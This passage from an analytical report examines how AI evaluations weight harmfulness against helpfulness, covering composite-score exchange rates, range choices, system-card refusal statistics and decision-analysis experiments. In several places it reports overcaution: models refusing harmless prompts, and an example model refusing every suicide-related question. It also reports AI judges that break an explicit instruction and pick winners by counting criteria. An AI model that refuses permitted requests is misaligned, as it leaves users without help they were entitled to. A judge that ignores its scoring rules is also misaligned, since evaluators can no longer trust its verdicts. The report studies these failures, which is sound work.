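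*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that take images as well as text, and its weights change with the query. GPT-4o scores each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and picks a pair of weights from five preset options. Queries that are only about being helpful get all the weight on helpfulness, and neutral ones get 0.5 on each. Each scale has a set range with five described levels, but the choice of weights depends on the type of query.

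With weights of 0.5 each, an answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness totals 0, the same as an answer that scores 0 on both. Someone who calls a query neutral may not realize that they are rating these two answers as equally good.

Wen and colleagues have GPT-4o repeat each annotation five times, then shift the weights towards whichever score varied less. They do this because a simple majority vote on the weights produced a lopsided distribution, and the model trained on it tended to settle on one fixed pair of weights. There is also a statistical case for giving a noisy score less influence. But the adjusted weights then depend on both how much a point is worth and how consistently GPT-4o measures it. If a later annotator scored harmlessness more consistently, the weights would change even if nobody's values had.

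Users can also supply the weights. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes two numbers adding up to one at the front of the prompt, such as 0.7 for harmless and 0.3 for helpful. They describe each number as the importance of that objective. The numbers apply to scores from reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Under the usual training formula, which the paper gives, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Few users would know this, and they aren't asked to compare anything in those units when they choose the weights.

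He and colleagues tested the method by checking whether the outputs ranked in the same order as the users' numbers, and they matched perfectly. So more weight on harmlessness does give more harmless answers, but the test doesn't show whether 0.7 gives the trade-off a user wanted. The training also penalizes the distance between the average rewards and the user's numbers themselves, so 0.7 works partly as a weight and partly as a target level for the harmlessness reward.

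*The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case where a range does enter the calculation. It covers chatbots that play characters, including villains, and notes that people typically set the weights on safety and role-playing quality by hand. Tang and colleagues instead use a formula that tends to raise the safety weight when a user's message resembles the villain's typical risky exchanges. The formula rescales each reward by its minimum and maximum. But nobody judges whether going from the minimum to the maximum on safety is worth more than doing so on role-playing, and the weights don't trade one against the other. The target for safety is always the maximum reward, and the role-playing weight only sets the target for role-playing quality. A weight of 0.25 puts that target halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

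No one in this work compared a stated fall in harmful answers with a stated rise in fulfilled requests. Two searches in December 2026, one of preprints from 2025 onwards and one of the open web, found no AI evaluation that elicits swing weights for harm against helpfulness. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a group could have done the same thing under another name, and companies don't publish everything that goes into their release decisions.

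*User-Defined Trade-Offs in LLM Benchmarking* uses multi-criteria methods to let a decision-maker set the trade-offs between accuracy, scale and sustainability. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's topic because it uses a few choices by each human rater to narrow down the possible weights on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

### Reading a published composite

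Most composites come with enough information to recover the exchange rate, in four steps.

1. Find the scale. Look up what each score measures, which results get 0 and 100, and whether anyone rescaled the scores before adding them.
2. Find the range. This means the ends between which the weight applies, and also the worst and best results among the options in the comparison. If the scores are on local scales and the ends aren't published, the rate can't be recovered.
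3. Compute the exchange rate by dividing each weight by the width of its range, and then the safety figure by the helpfulness figure.
4. State the rate in words, with an amount on each side.

Jeong and colleagues published enough to do all of this. They tested eleven merging methods on benchmarks that were not used to choose the proportions. The table gives two of the methods, both applied to Llama-3.1-8B. One is their own, SLIM, and the other is an evolutionary search that takes much more computation.

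| | SLIM | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 75.6% | 52.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 16.3% | 3.3% |
| Average of the four other scores | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Average of all five scores | 47.3 | 45.7 |

All five scores run from 0 to 100 without rescaling. The safety score is the percentage of 749 harmful prompts that the model refuses, so any harmful prompt it doesn't refuse counts as a harmful answer. The other four have little in common besides their range; for example, one is a win rate and another measures translation quality.

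The weights apply to the full range from 0 to 100, but the results cover much less of it. Among the eleven methods, the refusal rate for harmful prompts varies from 38.9% to 75.6%, and the average of the other four scores varies only from 34.5 to 44.0.

A point of safety adds 0.2 to the total and a point on the average of the other four benchmarks adds 0.8, so a point of safety is worth 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 points on that average. Refusing one more harmful prompt in a hundred therefore makes up for losing a quarter of a point on each of the other four benchmarks, or a whole point on one of them. Someone choosing a coding assistant might think this gives safety too much weight, while someone choosing a chatbot for teenagers might think it gives safety far too little.

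That rate treats the four capability scores as helpfulness. The rate between harmful answers and fulfilled legitimate requests is separate, and for this composite it has no upper limit. The average doesn't include a score for refusing harmless prompts, so the weight in the denominator is zero. A model could raise its composite score by refusing one more harmful prompt, no matter how many harmless prompts it also refused, as long as those refusals didn't lower its scores on the other four benchmarks.

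Jeong and colleagues measured this problem with 940 harmless prompts. On Llama, SLIM's average refusal rate was 16.3%, the highest of the eleven methods. They then replaced the safety score with a balanced one, the average of the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the percentage of harmless prompts not refused. This sets the exchange rate between the two percentages at exactly 1. Under the balanced score, SLIM fell from first place to second, behind the evolutionary search.

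SLIM's extra refusals of harmless prompts explain only part of its loss in the balanced version. SLIM refuses 23 points more of the harmful prompts than the evolutionary search does and is 3.8 points worse on the average of the other four scores, so it wins when the weight on refusing harmful prompts is more than 3.8 / 23, or about 0.16, of the combined weight on those four. That ratio is 0.25 in the original composite. In the balanced version, refusing harmful prompts gets only half of safety's fifth of the weight, so the ratio falls to 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. SLIM would have lost at that ratio even if it had refused no more harmless prompts than the evolutionary search. The gap between the two methods moved by 3.6 points, of which the halved weight accounts for 2.3 and the harmless refusals for 1.3.

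The published 20% weight on safety is a poor guide to how much safety decides in the Llama and Gemma-2-9B rankings, because that also depends on the ranges of the scores. On Llama, the difference between the safest and least safe method is worth 0.2 × 36.7 = 7.3 points of the composite, and the difference between the best and worst on everything else is worth 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6. On local scales, safety would therefore have a weight of about 0.49. Jeong and colleagues ran the same eleven methods on Gemma-2-9B, where the refusal rates for harmful prompts were much closer together (52.6% to 66.6%) and the other scores were further apart (35.0 to 51.9). There the weight would be about 0.17, although the published weight and the exchange rate of 0.25 are the same for both models.

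Jeong and colleagues also calculated what SLIM would choose if safety counted for less. At full weight, the specialized safety model makes up 30% of the Llama mixture. Its share falls to 13% when the safety weight is three quarters of the others, and to zero at half. On Gemma, its share is still 16% at half weight and reaches zero only when safety has no weight. These are predictions from a fitted curve, and nobody built or tested the new mixtures. But a researcher might well cut the exchange rate from 0.25 to 0.125 without thinking of it as a decision about harm, and on Llama that cut is predicted to remove the safety model.

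### Verdicts without stated weights

Instead of using a formula, some evaluations show an AI judge two answers and a list of criteria and ask which answer is better. These evaluations have no weights to read, and the judge has to resolve any conflict between the criteria in its own way. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called TradeoffBench to study what AI judges do in these cases.

The benchmark uses simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one example, both answers correctly compare 66 with 11, but only the first is complete and only the second is concise, so the criteria alone don't determine which is better.

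In the main experiment, the judges received the exact result on each criterion and a rule for using it, so they didn't have to read the answers. An answer won if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the two answers were level on every criterion, the judge had to call them equal, and if each was better on something, the judge had to call the pair undecided. The rule banned inventing weights or priorities, and it banned counting which answer passed more criteria.

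Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, got all 2,566 clear wins and all 289 ties right. On the 1,345 conflicts, Mistral-Small-24B still picked a winner 9% of the time, four other models did so between 10% and 26% of the time, and GLM-4-9B did so 81% of the time.

Part of this was position bias. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, GLM-4-9B chose the same position, and therefore the other answer, on 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap. All 577 were for the answer that passed more criteria, although the instructions had prohibited choosing by that rule.

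Counting passes gives every criterion equal weight, so the judges' choices in those 577 cases fit an exchange rate of 1 between any two criteria. If a rubric had one item about harm, a judge that counted passes would give avoiding harm the same weight as including a required word. Pan and colleagues caution that this describes the verdicts and doesn't show how the models reached them.

Reasoning nearly removed the problem. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule to leave conflicts undecided in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts, so a judge that reasons can mostly follow such an instruction. But ordinary evaluation prompts often contain no instructions about trade-offs.

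Pan and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, on the full text of the answers. They showed it 200 conflicts in both orders, for 400 presentations. When the prompt included the rule, the model never picked a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it picked one in 176 of the 400. In 57 of those, it may have stated or at least hinted at the assumption that settled the conflict. In the other 119 (29.8% of all 400), it left the assumption out. Some of those 119 responses contained only the criterion scores and a verdict.

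A reader can't work out the exchange rate from those 119 verdicts. Picking a winner without a rule isn't wrong in itself, since a person asked which answer is better would probably do the same. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference between 0 and 176. The tasks were arithmetic exercises with no harm in them, so 29.8% doesn't estimate how often judges pick a winner without a rule when they compare real answers for safety.

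A further test did include harm, using human ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It took 23 pairs of answers on which all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol had the explicit rule and should have left every pair undecided, but it picked a winner in 16 of 45 usable presentations. It followed the rule each time, but its own scores differed from the raters' and made one answer at least as good as the other on every criterion. Changing the weights would therefore not have altered any of these verdicts.

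## Choosing the measures and the ranges

To get better weights than these, an evaluator has to work out what a point on each measure amounts to when people use the model, and then set the worst and best levels between which each weight will apply. This has to happen before anyone is asked for weights, because people can't say how much a fall in harmful answers is worth until they know how many answers it covers, how bad those answers are and what they would give up for it.

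### From rates to consequences

To continue the invented example, suppose a model receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 legitimate ones. One percentage point of harmful-answer rate is then 10 harmful answers, and one percentage point of fulfilled-request rate is 99,990 legitimate requests. The second covers about ten thousand times as many requests as the first, though the two look alike in a benchmark table.

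| Model (invented numbers) | Harmful answers | Legitimate requests fulfilled | Legitimate requests not fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6,999,300 | 2,999,700 |
| B | 20 | 8,499,150 | 1,499,850 |
| C | 30 | 8,999,100 | 999,900 |

Choosing B over C prevents 10 harmful answers and leaves 499,950 more legitimate requests unfulfilled, or about 50,000 for each harmful answer prevented. Choosing A over B leaves about 150,000 unfulfilled for each one. A panel can give reasons for or against treating one harmful answer as that bad much more easily than it can for or against giving safety a weight of 0.7.

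The same conversion works for any exchange rate. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, then

$$\text{legitimate requests given up per harmful answer prevented} = \text{exchange rate} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The fraction is the number of legitimate requests per harmful request. For Models A, B and C, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 implied an exchange rate of 2.33 on raw percentages and 23.3 on local scales. The table applies the fraction to both rates.

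| Share of requests that are harmful | At an exchange rate of 2.33 | At an exchange rate of 23.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 23,300 | about 233,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,330 | about 23,300 |
| 1 in 100 | about 231 | about 2,310 |

The share of harmful requests therefore matters as much as the weights do. The right exchange rate would differ between a general chatbot and a tool for security testers, even if their benchmark rates were identical and the same person held the same values about both. Someone who would give up 23,300 legitimate requests to prevent one harmful answer needs an exchange rate of 2.33 when 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. When 1 in 100 is harmful, they need a rate of about 235, and would rather have a model that fulfilled no requests than accept a half-point increase in harmful answers. If they find that absurd, their figure of 23,300 was too high.

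Outsiders rarely know what share of requests is harmful. A developer can estimate it from logged requests, but the estimate depends on where the developer draws the line between harmful and legitimate. If the plausible values run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the panel should see the counts for both.

### Test rates and deployment rates

The conversion above assumes, usually wrongly, that a model fails as often in use as it does on the test. Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and some cards give a rate for both kinds of error. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's usage rules, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. It wrongly refused 0.08% of benign requests (±0.09 points), compared with 0.05% (±0.07 points) for Opus 4.

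On the invented traffic, the newer model would give about 15 fewer harmful answers and refuse about 3,000 more legitimate requests, or 200 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That figure is almost useless because the difference in refusals is smaller than either margin of error, so it could be zero. The count also treats every benign request the model didn't refuse as fulfilled, although an answer can be vague or wrong.

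The benign test prompts were probably harder than ordinary traffic as well. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the card for a later model, reports that model's harmless response rate as 99.78% and its benign refusal rate as 0.23%. The refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Most people ask a chatbot for help with an email or some code, so a test made of requests near dangerous topics will overstate how often a model refuses ordinary users.

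Tests of harmful requests have the same problem when developers pick difficult prompts. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 separately on standard and higher-difficulty requests, with harmful and benign versions of each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers challenging prompts in a separate section. A rate measured on difficult prompts applies only to those prompts. If they make up a tenth of the harmful requests in deployment and the model never fails on the rest, a test rate of 3% becomes a deployment rate of 0.3%, and Model C would give 3 harmful answers instead of the 30 in the table.

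The error can also go the other way, because people who want a harmful answer often ask more than once. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic cautions that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. If each attempt succeeded independently at the test rate, someone who made 100 attempts would get a harmful answer from Model A (1%) about 63% of the time and from Model C (3%) about 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person repeats what nearly worked and a model may refuse the same request every time. But against determined users, A's advantage could be much smaller than the threefold difference between the test rates.

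The system in the test may also differ from the one people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. In production, the safeguards would probably reduce both harmful answers and fulfilled requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for that model and expects its classifiers, the separate programs that screen exchanges, to keep blocking some benign uses.

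An evaluator who has the data should test the complete system on each type of request, multiply each failure rate by the number of requests of that type, and add up the results. Without the data, the evaluator should give the panel low and high estimates of the failure count. The invented example still assumes, for simplicity, that the failure rates found in testing also hold in actual use.

### How bad a harmful answer is

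An overall rate of harmful answers counts a description of how to grow cannabis the same as a protocol for a nerve agent. In Anthropic's results, Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless response rate on single requests than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Whether Opus 5.5 is the safer model therefore depends on how bad each kind of answer is.

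Along with the count, a panel therefore needs to be told what a typical harmful answer would let someone do, how many of the ten are of the worst kind, and whether the person could easily have found the same material elsewhere. If the kinds differ a lot, the evaluator can make each one a separate criterion with its own range. That adds questions for the panel and leaves fewer test prompts for estimating each rate, so two or three kinds are probably the practical limit.

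Legitimate requests differ in value too. The commentary on Opus 4.5 notes that Claude has traditionally let users talk their way past a mistaken refusal, in which case they only have to send an extra message. A refusal does far more harm when the user is in danger. Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question related to suicide. It could score well on a test that counts refusals while failing to support anyone or direct them to human help, and Anthropic regards refusing to engage with a user in crisis as a failure in itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, similarly objects to OpenAI's measures for mental health and self-harm, which track whether the model violated a policy. He cares most about whether the response helps or harms the user.

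### Weighting an indirect measure

People care about the harm that follows from an answer, such as a poisoning, but the harmful-answer rate measures that harm only indirectly. Decision analysts call such a measure a proxy attribute. Keeney and Raiffa argued in their 1976 book that weighting proxies requires complex inferences, which people may not be able to make consistently.

Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues tested that claim in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987), using choices about pollution control. Each participant judged one set of outcomes that differed in cost and the amount of pollution-related illness, and another set that differed in cost and the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness.

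A participant's judgements about illness should determine their judgements about emissions. Suppose avoiding one case of illness is worth $10,000 to a participant, and a tonne of emissions causes a fiftieth of a case on average. Cutting emissions by a tonne should then be worth $200 to them. These amounts are invented, and the calculation assumes every case counts the same. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, generalises this calculation.

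Nearly all the participants gave emissions more weight than the theory prescribed. The bias was large, and in a simulated policy decision it caused a substantial loss of expected utility, the theory's measure of how well a decision serves a person's preferences. Fischer and colleagues then compared three explanations. In the "best guess" model, people replace each emissions level with the illness they think it is most likely to cause. In the "worst case" model, they assume the most illness it could cause. In the "relative importance" model, they rely on a general attitude about how much one objective matters compared with another. The data strongly supported the relative importance model. Stewart and Ely had proposed a similar explanation for why weights respond so weakly to ranges.

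The experiment gives a good reason to avoid asking a panel to weigh benchmark rates, but it doesn't show which way the panel's error would go. Fischer and colleagues set one proxy against cost, which participants cared about directly. In an AI evaluation both measures are proxies, one for harm and the other for benefit. If people overweight both, the errors could partly cancel. A panel would probably overweight the harmful-answer rate more, because its name mentions the thing people fear, but this is a guess.

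The remedy is for people who know the traffic and the threats to estimate what a rate leads to, and for the panel to compare the consequences. Converting rates to numbers of answers requires one uncertain figure, the share of requests that are harmful. Estimating injuries also requires guessing how many people would act on an answer and how many of those would succeed, and each guess could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A forecast of 0.3 deaths built on such guesses would give the panel false confidence because it looks precise. Most evaluators should probably stop at numbers of answers and describe in words what could follow. The numbers will not remove every bias, since people in the surveys that Baron reviewed paid little attention to the quantity at stake.

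### Local, fixed and neutral-to-good ranges

Once the panel knows what a point means, the evaluator has to choose the ends of each range. A local scale takes its ends from the options being compared, so the panel judges the differences at stake and doesn't have to imagine a model that isn't a candidate. In his 1995 paper, Fischer defended local ranges because the differences between options may look negligible on a much wider scale. A narrow range also makes it safer to assume that the criteria don't interact and that a value function is a straight line.

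The weakness of a local scale is that it turns any difference, however small, into the full distance from 0 to 100. Suppose Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are the only two options. Their harmful-answer rates are 2.73% and 1.24%, a range of 1.49 points, and their refusal rates differ by 0.03 points. On local scales, a safety weight of 0.7 then implies an exchange rate of (0.7 / 1.49) / (0.3 / 0.03), or about 0.05. The evaluator would give up at most about 0.05 points of fulfilled requests to cut harmful answers by one point, compared with 23.3 points for Models A, B and C at the same weight. The 0.03-point difference that sets the helpfulness scale might also be measurement error.

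A fixed reference scale avoids this because its ends don't depend on the options. Monat says the ends can come from the best and worst a person has experienced, can imagine or could hope to achieve, or from limits set by a law or a customer. He also describes a universal scale, which covers every conceivable value, but considers it of little use because real options hardly differ on it. Raw percentages are a universal scale. A harmful-answer rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but no evaluator is choosing between a model that answers every harmful request and one that answers none.

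Some analysts choose narrower ends. Monat cites Trainor and Parnell, who used the "ideal" and "worst feasible" numbers of people needed to operate a rocket system, and Botta and Bahill, who suggested legal limits or the highest and lowest values ever expected. Fixed ends can still go out of date. In 1973, a colleague of Monat's thought 15 cents was an excellent price for a gallon of gasoline and 40 cents a terrible one. By the time Monat wrote, those figures had become $1.25 and $4.00. AI measures can change faster. The harmful-answer rates above fell from 2.73% for Opus 4 to 1.24% for Opus 4.1 and 0.22% for Opus 4.5, though the test prompts may have changed between cards. A scale from 0% to 5% that separated models well in mid-2025 would have put nearly all of them within a few points of the best score by the end of that year.

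The decision analyst Carlos Bana e Costa defines the scale by two recognizable levels, "neutral" at 0 and "good" at 100, instead of by extremes. Options can score below 0 or above 100, so the scale still works when a new option falls outside that range. He and his colleagues used this approach to build reusable models for judging bids to a Portuguese electricity transmission company. A reusable model needs its scale before the bids arrive, and so does a benchmark that will score new AI models every month.

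Pape (2020), in *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, shows how the two levels can be made concrete. To find out which decisions in a human resources department would benefit most from better data, he collected judgements from 24 professionals in 15 organisations. He defined each swing as an average organisation becoming one of the top 10% at making a particular kind of decision, so everyone had roughly the same improvement in mind. He argues that asking directly for importance would have been misleading, partly because people read a scale from 0 to 10 differently and partly because an important task may have little room for improvement. Administering payroll is highly relevant to a company, but most Western organisations already do it well enough, so better decisions about it are worth little. Refusing to help build a bomb could likewise deserve little weight in a model comparison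 if every candidate already does it nearly perfectly.

For Models A, B and C, suppose the evaluator treats a harmful-answer rate of 3% as neutral and 1% as good, and a fulfilled-request rate of 80% as neutral and 90% as good. These levels are invented too.

| Model | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 30 |

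Model B wins on these ranges, whereas with the same weights A won on local scales and C won on raw percentages. One percentage point of harm now counts as much as (0.7 / 2) / (0.3 / 10), or about 11.7, points of helpfulness. Well-chosen endpoints make the question easier to understand, but they don't make an importance weight correct. The panel still has to compare the swing in harm from 3% to 1% with the swing in helpfulness from 80% to 90%.

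### Monat's experiments

Monat disagrees with that last step because he wants plain importance weights on fixed scales. He tested his method in 2007 with 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who each used both methods on the same three cars.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $23,100 | $23,000 | $22,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
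| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |

For the fixed reference scales, each person named a very poor and an excellent price for a family sedan, and did the same for mileage. Performance and style kept their 0–10 ratings. People then put the data aside and weighted the criteria by importance, starting with 100 for the most important. For the local scales, they imagined a car at the worst level on every criterion, chose which criterion they would improve first, and rated the other swings against that one.

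Monat expected the Accord to come first and the Saturn to beat the Cavalier. The Saturn costs $100 more than the Cavalier but is slightly better on mileage and style and equal on performance. His expectation is reasonable, since the Saturn burns about 24 gallons less over 12,000 miles a year, and with gasoline at $3 a gallon the savings would cover the $100 in under a year and a half. He repeated the experiment in 2009 with plasma televisions and electric guitars. The table shows the share of people whose weights and scores produced the order he expected.

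| Expected order | Importance weights, fixed reference scales | Swing weights, local scales |
|---|---|---|
| Accord first | 100% | 97.6% |
| Saturn above Cavalier | 100% | 85.7% |
| Panasonic television first | 100% | 100% |
| Sony above Hitachi | 100% | 76.7% |
| Rickenbacker guitar first | 100% | 100% |
| Fender above Gibson | 97.6% | 95.1% |

With swing weights on local scales, 6 of the 42 people (14%) ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn. With importance weights on fixed scales, nobody did. The result was similar for the televisions. There was almost no difference for the guitars, which Monat attributes to how few people gave price a high weight.

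He also found that among people whose two methods agreed about the cars, the median weight on price fell from 0.32 as an importance weight to 0.11 as a swing weight. Among those whose methods disagreed, it fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. Those whose methods disagreed seem to have answered the swing question as if it were about importance, although the range of prices was only $200. Even 0.11 was probably too high, since the ranges people named for themselves suggest a weight of about 0.03 or 0.04, but the error was too small to change the order of the cars.

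The experiments are good evidence that swing weights on local scales can go wrong. They are much weaker evidence for importance weights, partly because Monat built these cases, like his calculated car example, to show the problems with local scales, so his fixed scales could hardly have failed. On the typical scales he reports, the Cavalier gains only 0.08 points on price, while the Saturn gains 0.56 on mileage and 1 on style. The Cavalier could win only if price had about twenty times the weight of either mileage or style. The perfect scores therefore reflect the choice of cars more than any skill in giving importance weights.

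The design also changed both the scale and the question. Nobody gave swing weights on the fixed scales, so the results can't separate the benefit of fixed ends from any benefit of asking about importance. Monat leaves that combination for future work. He suspects that it would correct for the range twice, once in the scale and once in the weight, but it corrects only once. Suppose an evaluator fixes the ends at 0% and 5% for harmful answers and at 50% and 100% for fulfilled requests. Weights of 0.7 on harm and 0.3 on helpfulness then imply an exchange rate of about 23.3 percentage points of fulfilled requests per point of harmful answers. If the evaluator moves the upper end for harmful answers to 10%, the same weights imply a rate of about 11.7, so the weight on harm has to increase to keep the original rate. Changing the scale doesn't increase that weight. The evaluator does so when answering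 a swing question about the new range.

Monat accepts that an importance weight assumes a range, and his participants had very different ranges in mind. The worst price they named for a family sedan varied from $22,000, less than the price of any car in the test, to $60,000, and the best price varied from $10,000 to $22,000. Two people could therefore give price the same weight and mean very different things by it. This matters little when each person is buying their own car, but it matters a great deal when an evaluator averages a panel's weights, so all panel members need the same fixed range.

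Most panel members will also struggle to supply the ends of a harmful-answer scale. In the television and guitar experiments, Monat asked people where their ends came from. Of the 30 answers from people unfamiliar with the product, 21 were based on what they imagined must or could exist. Of the 26 from people quite familiar with it, 23 were based on experience. Few people have experience of harmful-answer rates, so the ends they gave would mostly be imagined.

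In Monat's car study, 67% of participants preferred his importance weights and 21% preferred swing weights, which some found confusing. This matters because people who are confused by a question give worse answers. But a question about importance may be more comfortable because it leaves out the hard part, which is comparing amounts.

### Ranges for a single choice and for a leaderboard

For a single choice among a few models, the evaluator should use the range those models cover, so that the panel judges the differences actually at stake. With Models A, B and C, the panel would compare the swing from 30 harmful answers to 10 with the swing from about 7 million fulfilled legitimate requests to about 9 million. With only two criteria, it does not need to imagine any other changes. Before setting the range, the evaluator should remove any model that another candidate beats on both criteria,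 because it would widen the range but could not win. If the models differ on a criterion by less than the margin of error, the evaluator should treat them as equal on it rather than stretch the difference to fill a scale. The evaluator should not use importance weights with these scales, and the swing weights apply only to this choice.

A standing leaderboard needs scales with fixed ends, because on a local scale each new entry could change the trade-off between harm and helpfulness for the models already listed. A developer could improve one model's rank by entering a second, bad one. Neutral and good levels suit this use best. They should be based on consequences, such as the number of harmful answers a typical deployment would produce, and the panel should see those consequences when it weights the swings between the two levels. The leaderboard should publish the levels next to the weights.

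The operator should also let scores go below 0 and above 100. Otherwise, if 3% is the neutral level, a model that answers 10% of harmful requests would get the same safety score as one that answers 3%. Models will eventually improve past any fixed levels, so the operator should review them on announced dates and recalculate the weights whenever the levels change. One exchange rate can't suit every reader, because the share of harmful requests differs so much between uses. Publishing both measured rates alongside the total lets a reader with different traffic redo the conversion.

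## Deciding what should be a limit and not a weight

A weighted sum lets enough helpfulness make up for harm, however well the evaluator chooses the measures and ranges. At an exchange rate of 2.33, a model that fulfilled every legitimate request would score higher than Model A, which fulfils 70%, even if it answered 13% of harmful requests. On the invented traffic, it would give 130 harmful answers, compared with Model A's 10.

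If an evaluator objects to this result, the exchange rate between harm and helpfulness may be too low, the rate may need to rise as harm rises, or some harm may be unacceptable no matter how much helpfulness comes with it. This is worth settling before asking anyone for weights, because weights are useless if the person giving them would reject the formula that uses them.

### Testing whether the scores can be added

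Adding weighted scores assumes that a gain in helpfulness is worth the same at every level of harm. An evaluator can test this by measuring the gain against something outside the score, such as a delay in release. The evaluator asks a panel member how many weeks' delay they would accept to raise the fulfilled-request rate from 70% to 90% in a model that answers 1% of harmful requests, then repeats the question for a model that answers 10%. If the two answers match, addition is safe between those levels, provided a week's delay is equally bad in both cases. A panel member who would never release the second model might accept six weeks for the first and none for the second, and no pair of weights can represent that view.

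Asking only how much harm would cancel a gain in helpfulness is less informative. Someone might accept one extra percentage point of harmful answers for 20 more points of fulfilled requests when the harmful-answer rate is 1%, but only half a point when it is 10%. The gain they require per point of harm has doubled from 20 points to 40, which rules out linear value functions. Their values may still be additive if each extra point of harm is simply worse at 10% than at 1%, which a curved value function for harm would capture. Their answers to the delay question would then still match.

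Adding weighted scores fails badly when an evaluator scores single answers for both harmlessness and usefulness. Suppose someone asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, and the weights are 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for usefulness.

| Answer (invented scores) | Harmlessness | Usefulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Instructions that would work | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Garbled instructions that would fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

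The working instructions score higher than the garbled ones, and would with any positive weight on usefulness. Usefulness is good in an answer to a legitimate request, but here it adds to the harm. Curving the value functions won't help either, because the worth of usefulness changes from positive to negative depending on the request.

The remedy is to change the measures. The two rates for Models A, B and C already avoid the problem because they cover separate sets of requests. The more effective a harmful answer would be, the worse it then counts. Some requests could come from either a security tester or an intruder, and the evaluator has to decide how to classify those before scoring anything.

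### Limits, priorities and products

The simplest alternative to a pure weighted sum is a minimum standard followed by weighting. If *h*(*x*) is the harmful-answer rate of model *x* and *L* is the highest rate the evaluator will accept, then

$$V(x) = \begin{cases} w_1 v_1(x_1) + w_2 v_2(x_2) & \text{if } h(x) \le L \\ \text{excluded} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On raw percentages with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Model C ranked first and B second. A 2% limit on harm excludes C, so B ranks first. Harm still counts below the limit, but with these weights B's 15 extra points of fulfilled requests outweigh its extra point of harm.

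A limit excludes a model that barely exceeds it, however useful the model is. If the limit is harmful answers to 2.0% of requests on a test of 1,000 harmful requests, a model that gives 21 harmful answers is excluded, while one that gives 20 is not.

Strict priority compares the models on harm first and looks at helpfulness only to break ties:

$$x \text{ beats } y \text{ if } h(x) < h(y), \text{ or if } h(x) = h(y) \text{ and } f(x) > f(y)$$

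Here *f* is the fulfilled-request rate. Model A wins under this rule, but it would lose to a model that answered 0.9% of harmful requests and fulfilled only 5% of legitimate ones. On the invented traffic, choosing that model would prevent one harmful answer and leave 6.5 million more legitimate requests unfulfilled. SPA, the method by Huang and colleagues that puts trustworthiness first, is this kind of priority rule.

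An evaluator might soften the rule by treating harm rates within one point of each other as tied. Then B beats A on helpfulness, C beats B on helpfulness, and A beats C on harm, so no model wins. Fixed bands, such as 0–1% and 1–3%, avoid this cycle, but a tiny difference in harm rate can again decide the comparison when two models fall on either side of a boundary.

A product rule multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and uses the weights as exponents:

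$$V(x) = v_1(x_1)^{w_1} \times v_2(x_2)^{w_2}$$

In the next table, a harmful-answer rate of 5% scores 0 on safety and a rate of 0% scores 1. The helpfulness score is the share of legitimate requests fulfilled. The weights are 0.15 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. The last row adds a fourth model, also hypothetical, that scores 0 on safety and 1 on helpfulness.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Weighted sum | Product |
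|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| 5% harmful, 100% fulfilled | 0 | 1.00 | 0.850 | 0 |

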